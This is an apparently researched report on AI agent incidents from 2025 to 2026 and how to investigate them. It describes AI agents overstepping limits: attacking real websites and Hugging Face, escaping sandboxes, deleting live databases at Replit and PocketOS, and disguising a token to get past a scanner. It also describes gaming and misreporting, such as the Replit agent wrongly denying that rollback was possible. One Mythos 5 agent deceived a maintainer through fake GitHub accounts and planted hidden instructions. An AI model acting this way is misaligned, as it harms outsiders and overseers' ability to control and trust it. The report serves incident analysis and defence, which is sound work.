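Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, but it assumed the company had agreed to take part because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched. In reruns without changes, it engaged with the company's systems 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate, which was 67%. Adding a banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, nearly all of which was reading rather than attacking, and a firm note from the operator cut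 it to zero. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

The experiments also suggest that the internal research model's decision to stop, described in the July account, may have been lucky. When Anthropic reran it from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic points out that even a small chance of stopping at each step could add up over a long run, if the decisions are fairly independent.

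Giving the model a way to quit made a much larger difference. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 model had also been inclined to stop, but it had no working command for doing so. A reliable way to quit would be an easy safeguard to add to any test in which the target might fail.

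The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the incidents on the evaluation supply chain rather than on four independent model failures. This is a fair account of the immediate cause, and Anthropic agrees that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. But someone will leave a connection open again, and the outcome will depend partly on how readily the model stops.

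### Possible causes in training

Anthropic found no single source of the biased reasoning. Many of its training tasks use imitation websites, so a model is often right to conclude that it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Such behaviour became less common during training, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

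Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably made matters worse. The company had trained two, only one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish an impossible task. It chose the other because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly lower. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

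### Testing more models in simulated incidents

The real incidents involved only seven runs, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them. In these tests, an AI auditor simulated the environment, including the websites and people the model encountered. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the exercise's stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario used coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

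| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models in the table, did far better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario, but no better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The improvement therefore reflects Mythos 5's poor result more than steady progress. The sandbox results improve more consistently. Anthropic cautions against giving much weight to the exact order of the models, which depends on details of the auditor.

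The absolute rates are also likely to be too high, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks or leave their permissions unclear. Both newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so those actions did no damage. But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it published a real package, so a model's stated belief is not much of a safeguard.

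Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its ordinary models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that was deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This is close to the comparison missing from OpenAI's account of its own incident, and it supports the idea that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to such attacks. It is only a partial test, because Anthropic made the security flaws easy to exploit, left notes explaining how to attack, and used its own model rather than OpenAI's.

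### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

All of Anthropic's real incidents began with a prompt that was wrong about internet access. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident that did not involve this error, because it had deliberately connected the agents to the internet.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Seven models took part in 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

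The most serious actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that mistakenly concluded that infecting a software developer's open-source projects would give it control of a machine in the exercise. According to SC Media, it drew this conclusion because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in its sandbox's network records. The agent opened a GitHub account under a false name and submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) to a project called myNetwork. The change contained code for installing malware.

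Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer. The agent edited the code to hide its purpose, claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It also created a second false account, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found it helpful. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt himself after reading both accounts' replies. He ran the code in his own sandbox, analysed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request.

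The agent also hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in a post on another of the developer's projects. It sent deceptive emails to two developers, and some of the emails included malicious downloads. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had left behind, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message boards.

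AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. It can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, because the agent's written reasoning gives conflicting evidence. The behaviour was also partly due to a mistake by AISI, which gave some agents the prompt for the easier network while they worked on the harder one. This led them to think that no permitted solution existed. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the right instructions, so neither a false statement about the internet nor an apparently impossible task was necessary for Mythos 5 to behave this way.

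Publicity is a weak explanation for the AISI incident, though Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the companies' incidents were stunts to show how powerful their models were. AISI has no models to sell, GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and Demir had argued with the accounts before AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

The figure of 10 runs out of 122, about 8%, is not a failure rate for released AI products. AISI had removed the filters that the public versions have, and it used configurations that nobody can buy. The runs all involved hacking challenges, some with the wrong prompt, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The runs were also not independent trials, since some agents built on what others had left online. The figure for Mythos 5 alone, 9 runs out of 43, applies only to this set-up too, and AISI does not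 know how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

### Cases on government and other public websites

Several other disclosures are harder to classify because less is known about how the agents reached the internet. Axadle's *Anthropic Discloses Fake Police Tip Among New Rogue AI Incidents* reports that OpenAI apologised in September after an agent hacked an Australian health data portal, apparently the Medicare portal on the Mitiga executive's list. The article calls this the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The agent could have broken out of a sandbox or used a connection that someone had left open, so the case may belong with either group.

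The Next Web reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and TechRadar includes Google in its count of disclosed cases from training and testing. It is also unclear in these cases whether the agent had to break through a boundary, because knowing that it was in a test is not enough to tell.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, including some on US federal, state and local government websites. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete. Anthropic responded to these cases by restricting some kinds of internet access during testing, which suggests the agents were being tested with an open connection.

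Other agents obtained public data without paying the usual fee or exploited a weakness in a university's online tool, according to Axadle. Some used link-shortening services to get around restrictions. If those restrictions were meant to control where the agents could browse, getting around them was closer to a breakout, though a very minor one.

The circumstances of the false police tip are clearer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 interacted with randomly selected websites. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the site's tip form, writing that it might have information about a case and remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The site flagged the tip as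 spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic did not tell the police about it until October.

The model had permission to use the website, but the limits on what it could do there were incomplete. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports, in Greek, that the model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. The instructions did not explicitly rule out filling in forms. People would expect an agent not to invent evidence in a murder case, so this looks like a breach of an implicit limit under the US agencies' definition. A stricter reader could argue that the instruction about destructive consequences already forbade it, since a false tip can send investigators after an innocent person.

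## Agents that did damage with access they had been given

Anyone can fill in the Philadelphia police's tip form, so Claude Haiku 4.5 needed no stolen password or security flaw to send its false report. Coding agents inside companies are often in a similar position, because they hold credentials that live systems accept or can find them nearby.

### A shared database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. He had worked on it for more than 100 hours over nine days using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests.

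The agent could change the app's database directly. Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent had no access to that documentation, according to SaaStr, so its claim may have been a guess.

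In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit started giving apps separate development and live databases, and its current documentation describes agent sessions that connect to the development database. Replit also began work on a mode for discussing changes without making any. SaaStr accepts some blame for assuming that the databases were separate, but doubts that the new mode can enforce a freeze.

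### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent work on Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. @IT's Japanese-language article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes the task as fixing a minor bug.

Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not require a second person to approve its changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire reported both these claims and Amazon's rebuttal.

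Amazon says that one service failed in one of its 39 regions, that the failure did not affect computing, storage or databases, and that it received no enquiries from customers. It does not explain how engineers restored the service.

Amazon was both the vendor and the customer of Kiro, the agent involved. It blames user error, citing a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without intervening. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live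 systems that customers use).

The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened in another part of Amazon.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the company's system. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

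The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the live database and its attached backups with a single request. This took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

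Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and eventually used them to recover the data. Both companies told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But Crane had reported the deletion publicly within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

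Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, his colleague Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately, while Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. Railway has since added the delay to direct requests. Crane blames Cursor as well as Railway. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a statement when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

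Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live database. However, the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where the holder can act, not what the holder can do there. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live system, even a project token might have allowed the deletion. (Railway does offer finer permissions, but for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.)

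### A GitHub post from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model's best-documented failure only partly fits with the other cases in this section, because the model had to get past a sandbox first.

The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, and the sandbox was supposed to block outside access. But the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit a pull request on GitHub, and the agent followed those. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this agent spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published its method.

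OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of those submissions came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The method was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back, and the same route could have exposed something confidential.

In another case, the agent tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, the agent disguised the token and tried again, telling the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

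After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to stop on the machine. The low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it could run.

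OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. The report concerns its own staff's use of such models. OpenAI published it a week after the attack on Hugging Face, which arose from a hacking test.

### How a small mistake becomes a large loss

The Replit, Amazon and PocketOS agents all had far more access than their tasks required. An agent fixing a small bug does not need permission to delete a whole environment. People often grant broad access because it is quicker than working out what access a task needs. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

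Poor separation between test and live systems made these permissions more dangerous. Replit had no such separation. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked on the live system. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

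Giving an agent a separate folder to work in may not protect live files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links to live folders. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes.

Such mistakes are hard to correct when commands take effect immediately. Railway's API was designed for scripts, whose writers decide in advance what to delete. An agent can decide to delete something halfway through a task, without anyone having considered the deletion. Some toolmakers are removing the most dangerous commands. Prisma, which makes database software, has removed the reset command from its latest version.

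Backups are the last protection against data loss, but they fail if the action that destroys the data can also delete them. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway had copies that the agent could not delete with its token. Similarly, Lemkin's rollback worked because the agent had damaged the database but not the saved versions.

Separate databases would probably have prevented the loss at Replit, and a delay on deletions would have made the one at PocketOS easy to undo. Amazon's new peer review might have stopped Kiro, but human approval is less reliable than it sounds. @IT reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while an automatic classifier blocked it 89% of the time. The share of testers who stopped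 it fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic makes the classifier, and people may be more careful with their own data than in an experiment. Still, the decline over a session suggests that operators should save human approval for the few actions they can't undo.

### Why an instruction is not a permission limit

Lemkin's warnings became part of the text that the model used to choose its next action. They made some actions less likely, but no other program checked the agent's commands against them. A permission limit is enforced outside the model, so if an account has no right to delete tables, the database rejects any command to delete one, whatever the model has read or concluded. Crane makes the same point about Cursor's safety rules: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

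Instructions also leave gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database clearly goes against the rule's purpose, but its wording covers only git commands. OpenAI's agent had two conflicting sets of instructions, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

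Telling an agent to stop can also fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected the assistant OpenClaw to her main Gmail account after it had worked properly on a test account. 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

Instructions are still useful. When OpenAI reran its hacking test with clearer instructions, attacks on outside infrastructure fell sharply. But while instructions make harmful actions less frequent, they don't limit the harm an agent can do when it takes one.

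Permission limits can fail too, as OpenAI's sandbox did when the agent found a way through it. They are also too crude for some jobs. An email assistant needs permission to delete messages if its user wants a tidy inbox, but no ordinary setting can restrict it to the messages she won't miss. For tasks like that, a way to undo the agent's actions is more useful than a stricter limit.

### Agent fault or permission fault

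Amazon argues that the Kiro outage was an access failure because a person with the same role could have caused it. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that nobody had until an AI agent did. The two positions are compatible, since the permissions made the outage possible and the agent chose the action that caused it.

The practical argument for Amazon's reading is that companies already know how to fix permissions. They limit what employees can do because people make mistakes, and the same limits would have contained these agents. Investigating a model's reasoning takes longer and may not produce anything the company can act on.

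On the other hand, an employee who hit a login problem in a test system would probably ask a colleague before trying a token from an unrelated file. If a model often uses such tokens without asking, fixing one customer's permissions doesn't protect the next customer. The developer needs to know about the pattern, because only the developer can retrain the model.

Under the US agencies' definition, loose permissions do not stop an event from being a control incident. Three of the four cases fit reasonably well:

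- **OpenAI:** This is the clearest case, because the agent broke both an explicit instruction and a technical barrier. Whether the action was significant, as the definition requires, is more doubtful, since it caused the least damage of the four.
- **Replit:** The agent broke an explicit freeze, although changing the database had been part of its job for days.
- **PocketOS:** Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or to use that token. The case for an ordinary access failure is that the company had left a powerful token within reach, and that the agent seems to have misjudged what it was deleting rather than tried to escape control.

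Kiro's case is the weakest evidence that an agent disobeyed instructions. The engineers had let it make changes, and no report mentions an instruction that it ignored. Rebuilding the environment may have been a poor way of doing what they asked. Unless Amazon releases the task instructions and the transcript, it is safer to describe the incident as a failure of access control.

A definition that included every careless deletion would make serious reports hard to find among minor ones. Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI systems escaping human control, argues that official references to "loss of control" need not cover every minor deviation. But it would be worse to exclude every case in which permissions were too broad, because that was true of nearly all these incidents. A company could then keep almost any incident outside the definition by pointing to its own mistake in granting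 too much access.

### Evidence beyond the user's account

The Replit and PocketOS stories began as angry posts by customers, but the vendors confirmed the central facts. Masad acknowledged that Replit's agent had deleted live data. Abdelwahab published the same deletion request as Crane and confirmed what the token could do. Amazon confirmed an outage and a permissions error, but its public reply does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The Stack notes that the reply also does not answer the question of an agent's access to production. OpenAI's account of its agent has some outside support, because the GitHub request and the submissions that cite it are public.

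There is much less evidence about why the agents acted as they did. Crane presents the agent's written "confession" as proof that it knowingly broke its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. A model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, and that explanation may have little to do with what caused the mistake.

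Press reports give different reasons for the command that the Replit agent ran. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent as saying that it "panicked" and ran the command after the database appeared empty. Taken literally, this means the data seemed to be missing before the command that supposedly deleted it. @IT reports instead that the agent considered rebuilding the tables the cleanest fix. The full transcript and the database logs could show which account is right, if either is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies missing records, such as the chain of thought, as a general weakness of incident reporting, which relies largely on public information.

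There is even less evidence for other cases. The developer who lost 48,000 files described the loss in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In Sweden, a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit of a television series. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent was involved.

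## What the logs recorded and what they left out

Even if TV4 published its findings, they might not settle whether an agent deleted the edit. Each kind of record covers only part of what an agent does, and the records may be split among several organisations.

### Five kinds of record

| Record | Who holds it | What it can prove | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's operator, and sometimes the model's developer | What the agent read, wrote and tried to do | Sometimes, by interfering with the tools whose results go into it |
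| Host and network logs | Whoever runs the sandbox and its network | Which programs ran and which addresses the machine contacted | Yes, if it takes over the machine that stores them |
| Identity and permission logs | The organisation that issued the credential | Who received a credential, when someone used it and what it allowed | Only with administrator rights over the identity system |
| The receiving platform's logs | The platform on which the agent acted | Which requests arrived and what they changed | Only by breaking into the platform |
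| Publication record | The package registry | Which account uploaded which file, and when | It may be able to delete its package, but not normally the registry's record of the upload |

Only the transcript contains the agent's instructions and written reasoning, so it is the best evidence of whether anyone asked for an action. It is weaker evidence of what happened on the machine. If an agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but the script could have contacted twenty servers without printing anything. Host and network logs can record activity that the transcript leaves out.

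Wijk and colleagues reviewed transcripts and found that agents had altered small parts of a small share of them. Investigators therefore need to compare a transcript with records that the agent could not reach. Logs on a machine the agent has taken over are a poor choice, because an agent that can run commands on a machine can often control its log files too. At OpenAI, agents could run commands on the package proxy itself.

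The platform's logs are much harder for an agent to change, but they lack context. The request that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, did not show whether a person had wanted the deletion.

### Which agent did it

According to its technical report, OpenAI had designed its research environment partly to avoid "insufficient attribution" of what models did on the network. But many of the agents there used the same credential for the package proxy, so a login log would have listed them as one user. To find out which agent made a request, an investigator would have had to match the request's time and network address to a sandbox, or find the request in a transcript. Both are difficult with tens of thousands of agents running.

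Agents made this harder by creating their own accounts. On 26 June they added two administrator accounts to the proxy within nine minutes, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 more from the rebuilt version. The agents also obtained anonymous access tokens that would have stayed valid for a year. Staff had issued none of these accounts or tokens, so OpenAI had no reason to have a list linking them to particular runs.

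Wijk and colleagues also misread a name on the message board. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI's offices that it was an agent's name. Two agents had names that began with "PHASEONE" and ended differently, because both had the same task. The investigators also had to reconstruct message times, so these may be slightly wrong.

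OpenAI is setting up a "consistent baseline of platform-level monitoring" across its research environments. This will cover identities and permissions, network traffic, and the control plane (the part of a cloud system that creates and configures machines). OpenAI is also adding more sensors on host machines. The plan implies that coverage in July varied from one environment to another.

Because of the gaps, many events that OpenAI's timeline describes as the first "known" or "confirmed" case may not have been the first. The timeline dates the first file that an agent wrote to the proxy to 20 April, 18 days before the failed attack during the spreadsheet task, but the behaviour could have begun earlier without leaving a record that anyone has found.

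OpenAI preserved a copy of the compromised proxy's storage before bringing the rebuilt version online. Without it, the rebuild could have destroyed much of the evidence of what agents had done there in May and June.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no transcripts, so it had to work backwards from the damage. By 16 July it had run AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates this took hours instead of days. The company could describe the break-in in some detail, but it didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it.

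Hugging Face had first tried commercial models for this work. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs within the company.

The fuller timeline that followed in late July relied heavily on the agents' logs from the hijacked Modal application, some of which the company had retrieved while shutting the agents out. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it matched the commands in those logs with its own platform records and sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had split up and encrypted many of the programs and commands they sent, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help decipher most of them.

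These logs survived partly by luck. The agents had full control of the application, so they could have deleted or falsified its records. The matches with Hugging Face's own logs make the reconstruction credible. The company would have had far less evidence if the agents had left no logs on a machine it could reach.

The two companies identified who was responsible by comparing their findings. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored at Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and in its own investigation it had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy and the same Organization 1 account. Together, these findings were much stronger evidence than the credentials alone, since stolen credentials can be passed from person to person.

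Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the later timeline, which still describes the attacker as a single agent trying to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had transcripts, counted about 700 agents and found that many focused more on the scorer than on the solutions. The logs available to Hugging Face were good evidence of the commands and the data they reached, but much poorer evidence of how many agents took part and what they were trying to do.

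### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic had the opposite problem, with plenty of transcripts but no easy way to find the ones that mattered. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose any incidents quickly, it gave the search to an AI agent, which found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6.

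Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training runs, logs from subagents (agents that other agents start) and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

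The July search failed because it left out relevant transcripts. Anthropic had no reliable list of which tests could reach the internet, which was also why the incidents had happened. Complete network logs would have been a better place to start, since they would record a test machine's outside connections whatever the model wrote.

The larger search makes it unlikely that many other serious cases with a visible sign of internet access remain undetected in the transcripts it covered. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because a method that caught each serious case only half the time would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about these cases before it ran the search, which could have made them easier to catch.

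The first scan could have missed a script that went online without printing an address. The second scan depended on Claude's judgement. In separate tests, Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. The large search caught that incident, but similar reasoning might have hidden one that nobody knew about.

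A search of this kind cannot cover runs that a company did not record or include. The result also does not rule out less serious cases, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which TechRadar reported went undetected for 72 days.

Searches also improve as people learn what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of old training and test runs and, with hindsight, got better at finding this kind of behaviour. A company that has deleted its old transcripts cannot search them again with better methods.

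### What to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose keeping activity logs, documentation of the AI system and information about its tools. An incident report would contain the exact model version, basic facts about the tools and any parts of the log that were safe to share. The developer, or the company deploying the agent, would keep the rest in case investigators asked for it. That would include:

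- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for other components, such as filters, with times and identifiers;
- a history of changes to each version of the model and its harness;
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it;
- how the agent got access to each tool.

Their examples of the last item are credentials from the user or developer, an account the agent created, and tools that need no login. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest adding a category for credentials that the agent found or stole. This category would distinguish the Replit agent, which used access it was given for its job, from the PocketOS agent, which took a token from an unrelated file.

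The paper illustrates why these details matter with EchoLeak, a flaw researchers reported in 2025 that could let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. According to the paper, the public information does not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a trusted request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first problem might require better separation of emails from instructions, and the second might require changes to how the model responds to attacks. The missing logs would help investigators determine which problem occurred.

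A model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators may also need to run the model again. The US agencies' guidance recommends preserving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the surrounding environment as far as an investigation requires. Anthropic could run its experiments with edited transcripts because it still had the models. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance also tells operators to check that logging works before they restart an agent.

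The Mitiga executive who wrote the TechRadar piece recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential with limited permissions. A platform's log would then identify one agent instead of a whole group, and the operator could revoke its access without affecting the others. Saul (2026), who leads the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to prepare for incidents by listing their non-human identities, including service accounts, access keys and tokens that let one service act for another. PocketOS might have discovered from such a list that its domain-management token could also delete storage.

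Separate credentials help less if an agent finds someone else's. The receiving platform could use an agent identifier, a label sent with each request, to work out which operator to contact. But an agent that writes its own requests can leave the label out or copy another agent's. Adding the label at a gateway outside the sandbox would be safer. According to National Law Review, the US guidance already recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. However, OpenAI's package proxy shows that agents may attack the gateway too.

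The Mitiga executive also wants companies to keep logs beyond the agent's reach and to check the agent's account of itself. A platform's own log is beyond the agent's reach unless the agent breaks into the platform. An operator can get similar protection by immediately copying its logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. No agent should hold a credential for that system.

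These logs also have to be kept until the victim learns of the breach. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period, and reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. A victim with 90-day logs would have had six days to save the earliest evidence in the Australian case, while in the Google case the logs from the time of the breach would already have been deleted.

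NIST may update its log management guide to cover AI systems, including evidence for investigations, according to MeriTalk. Participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted records of models' reasoning, ExecutiveGov reports.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Complete transcripts can contain people's emails, files and passwords. When Ezell and his co-authors wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The researchers accept a limited default period but would extend it for investigations and for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases. They also suggest restricting who qualifies for these no-storage agreements.

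A thirty-day retention period would have been far too short for the Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic found about seven months after it happened. That incident occurred in a test, and most test transcripts contain little information about real users, so developers have a much weaker privacy reason to delete them than to delete customers' conversations. Transcripts of incidents are an exception, because the agent may have copied strangers' data into them. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, read the chat histories of a real company's users.

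Stored logs are also a security risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were partly looking for records of earlier test runs. Before storing a transcript, operators can replace each password or key with an identifier, so that investigators can still trace the credential's use.

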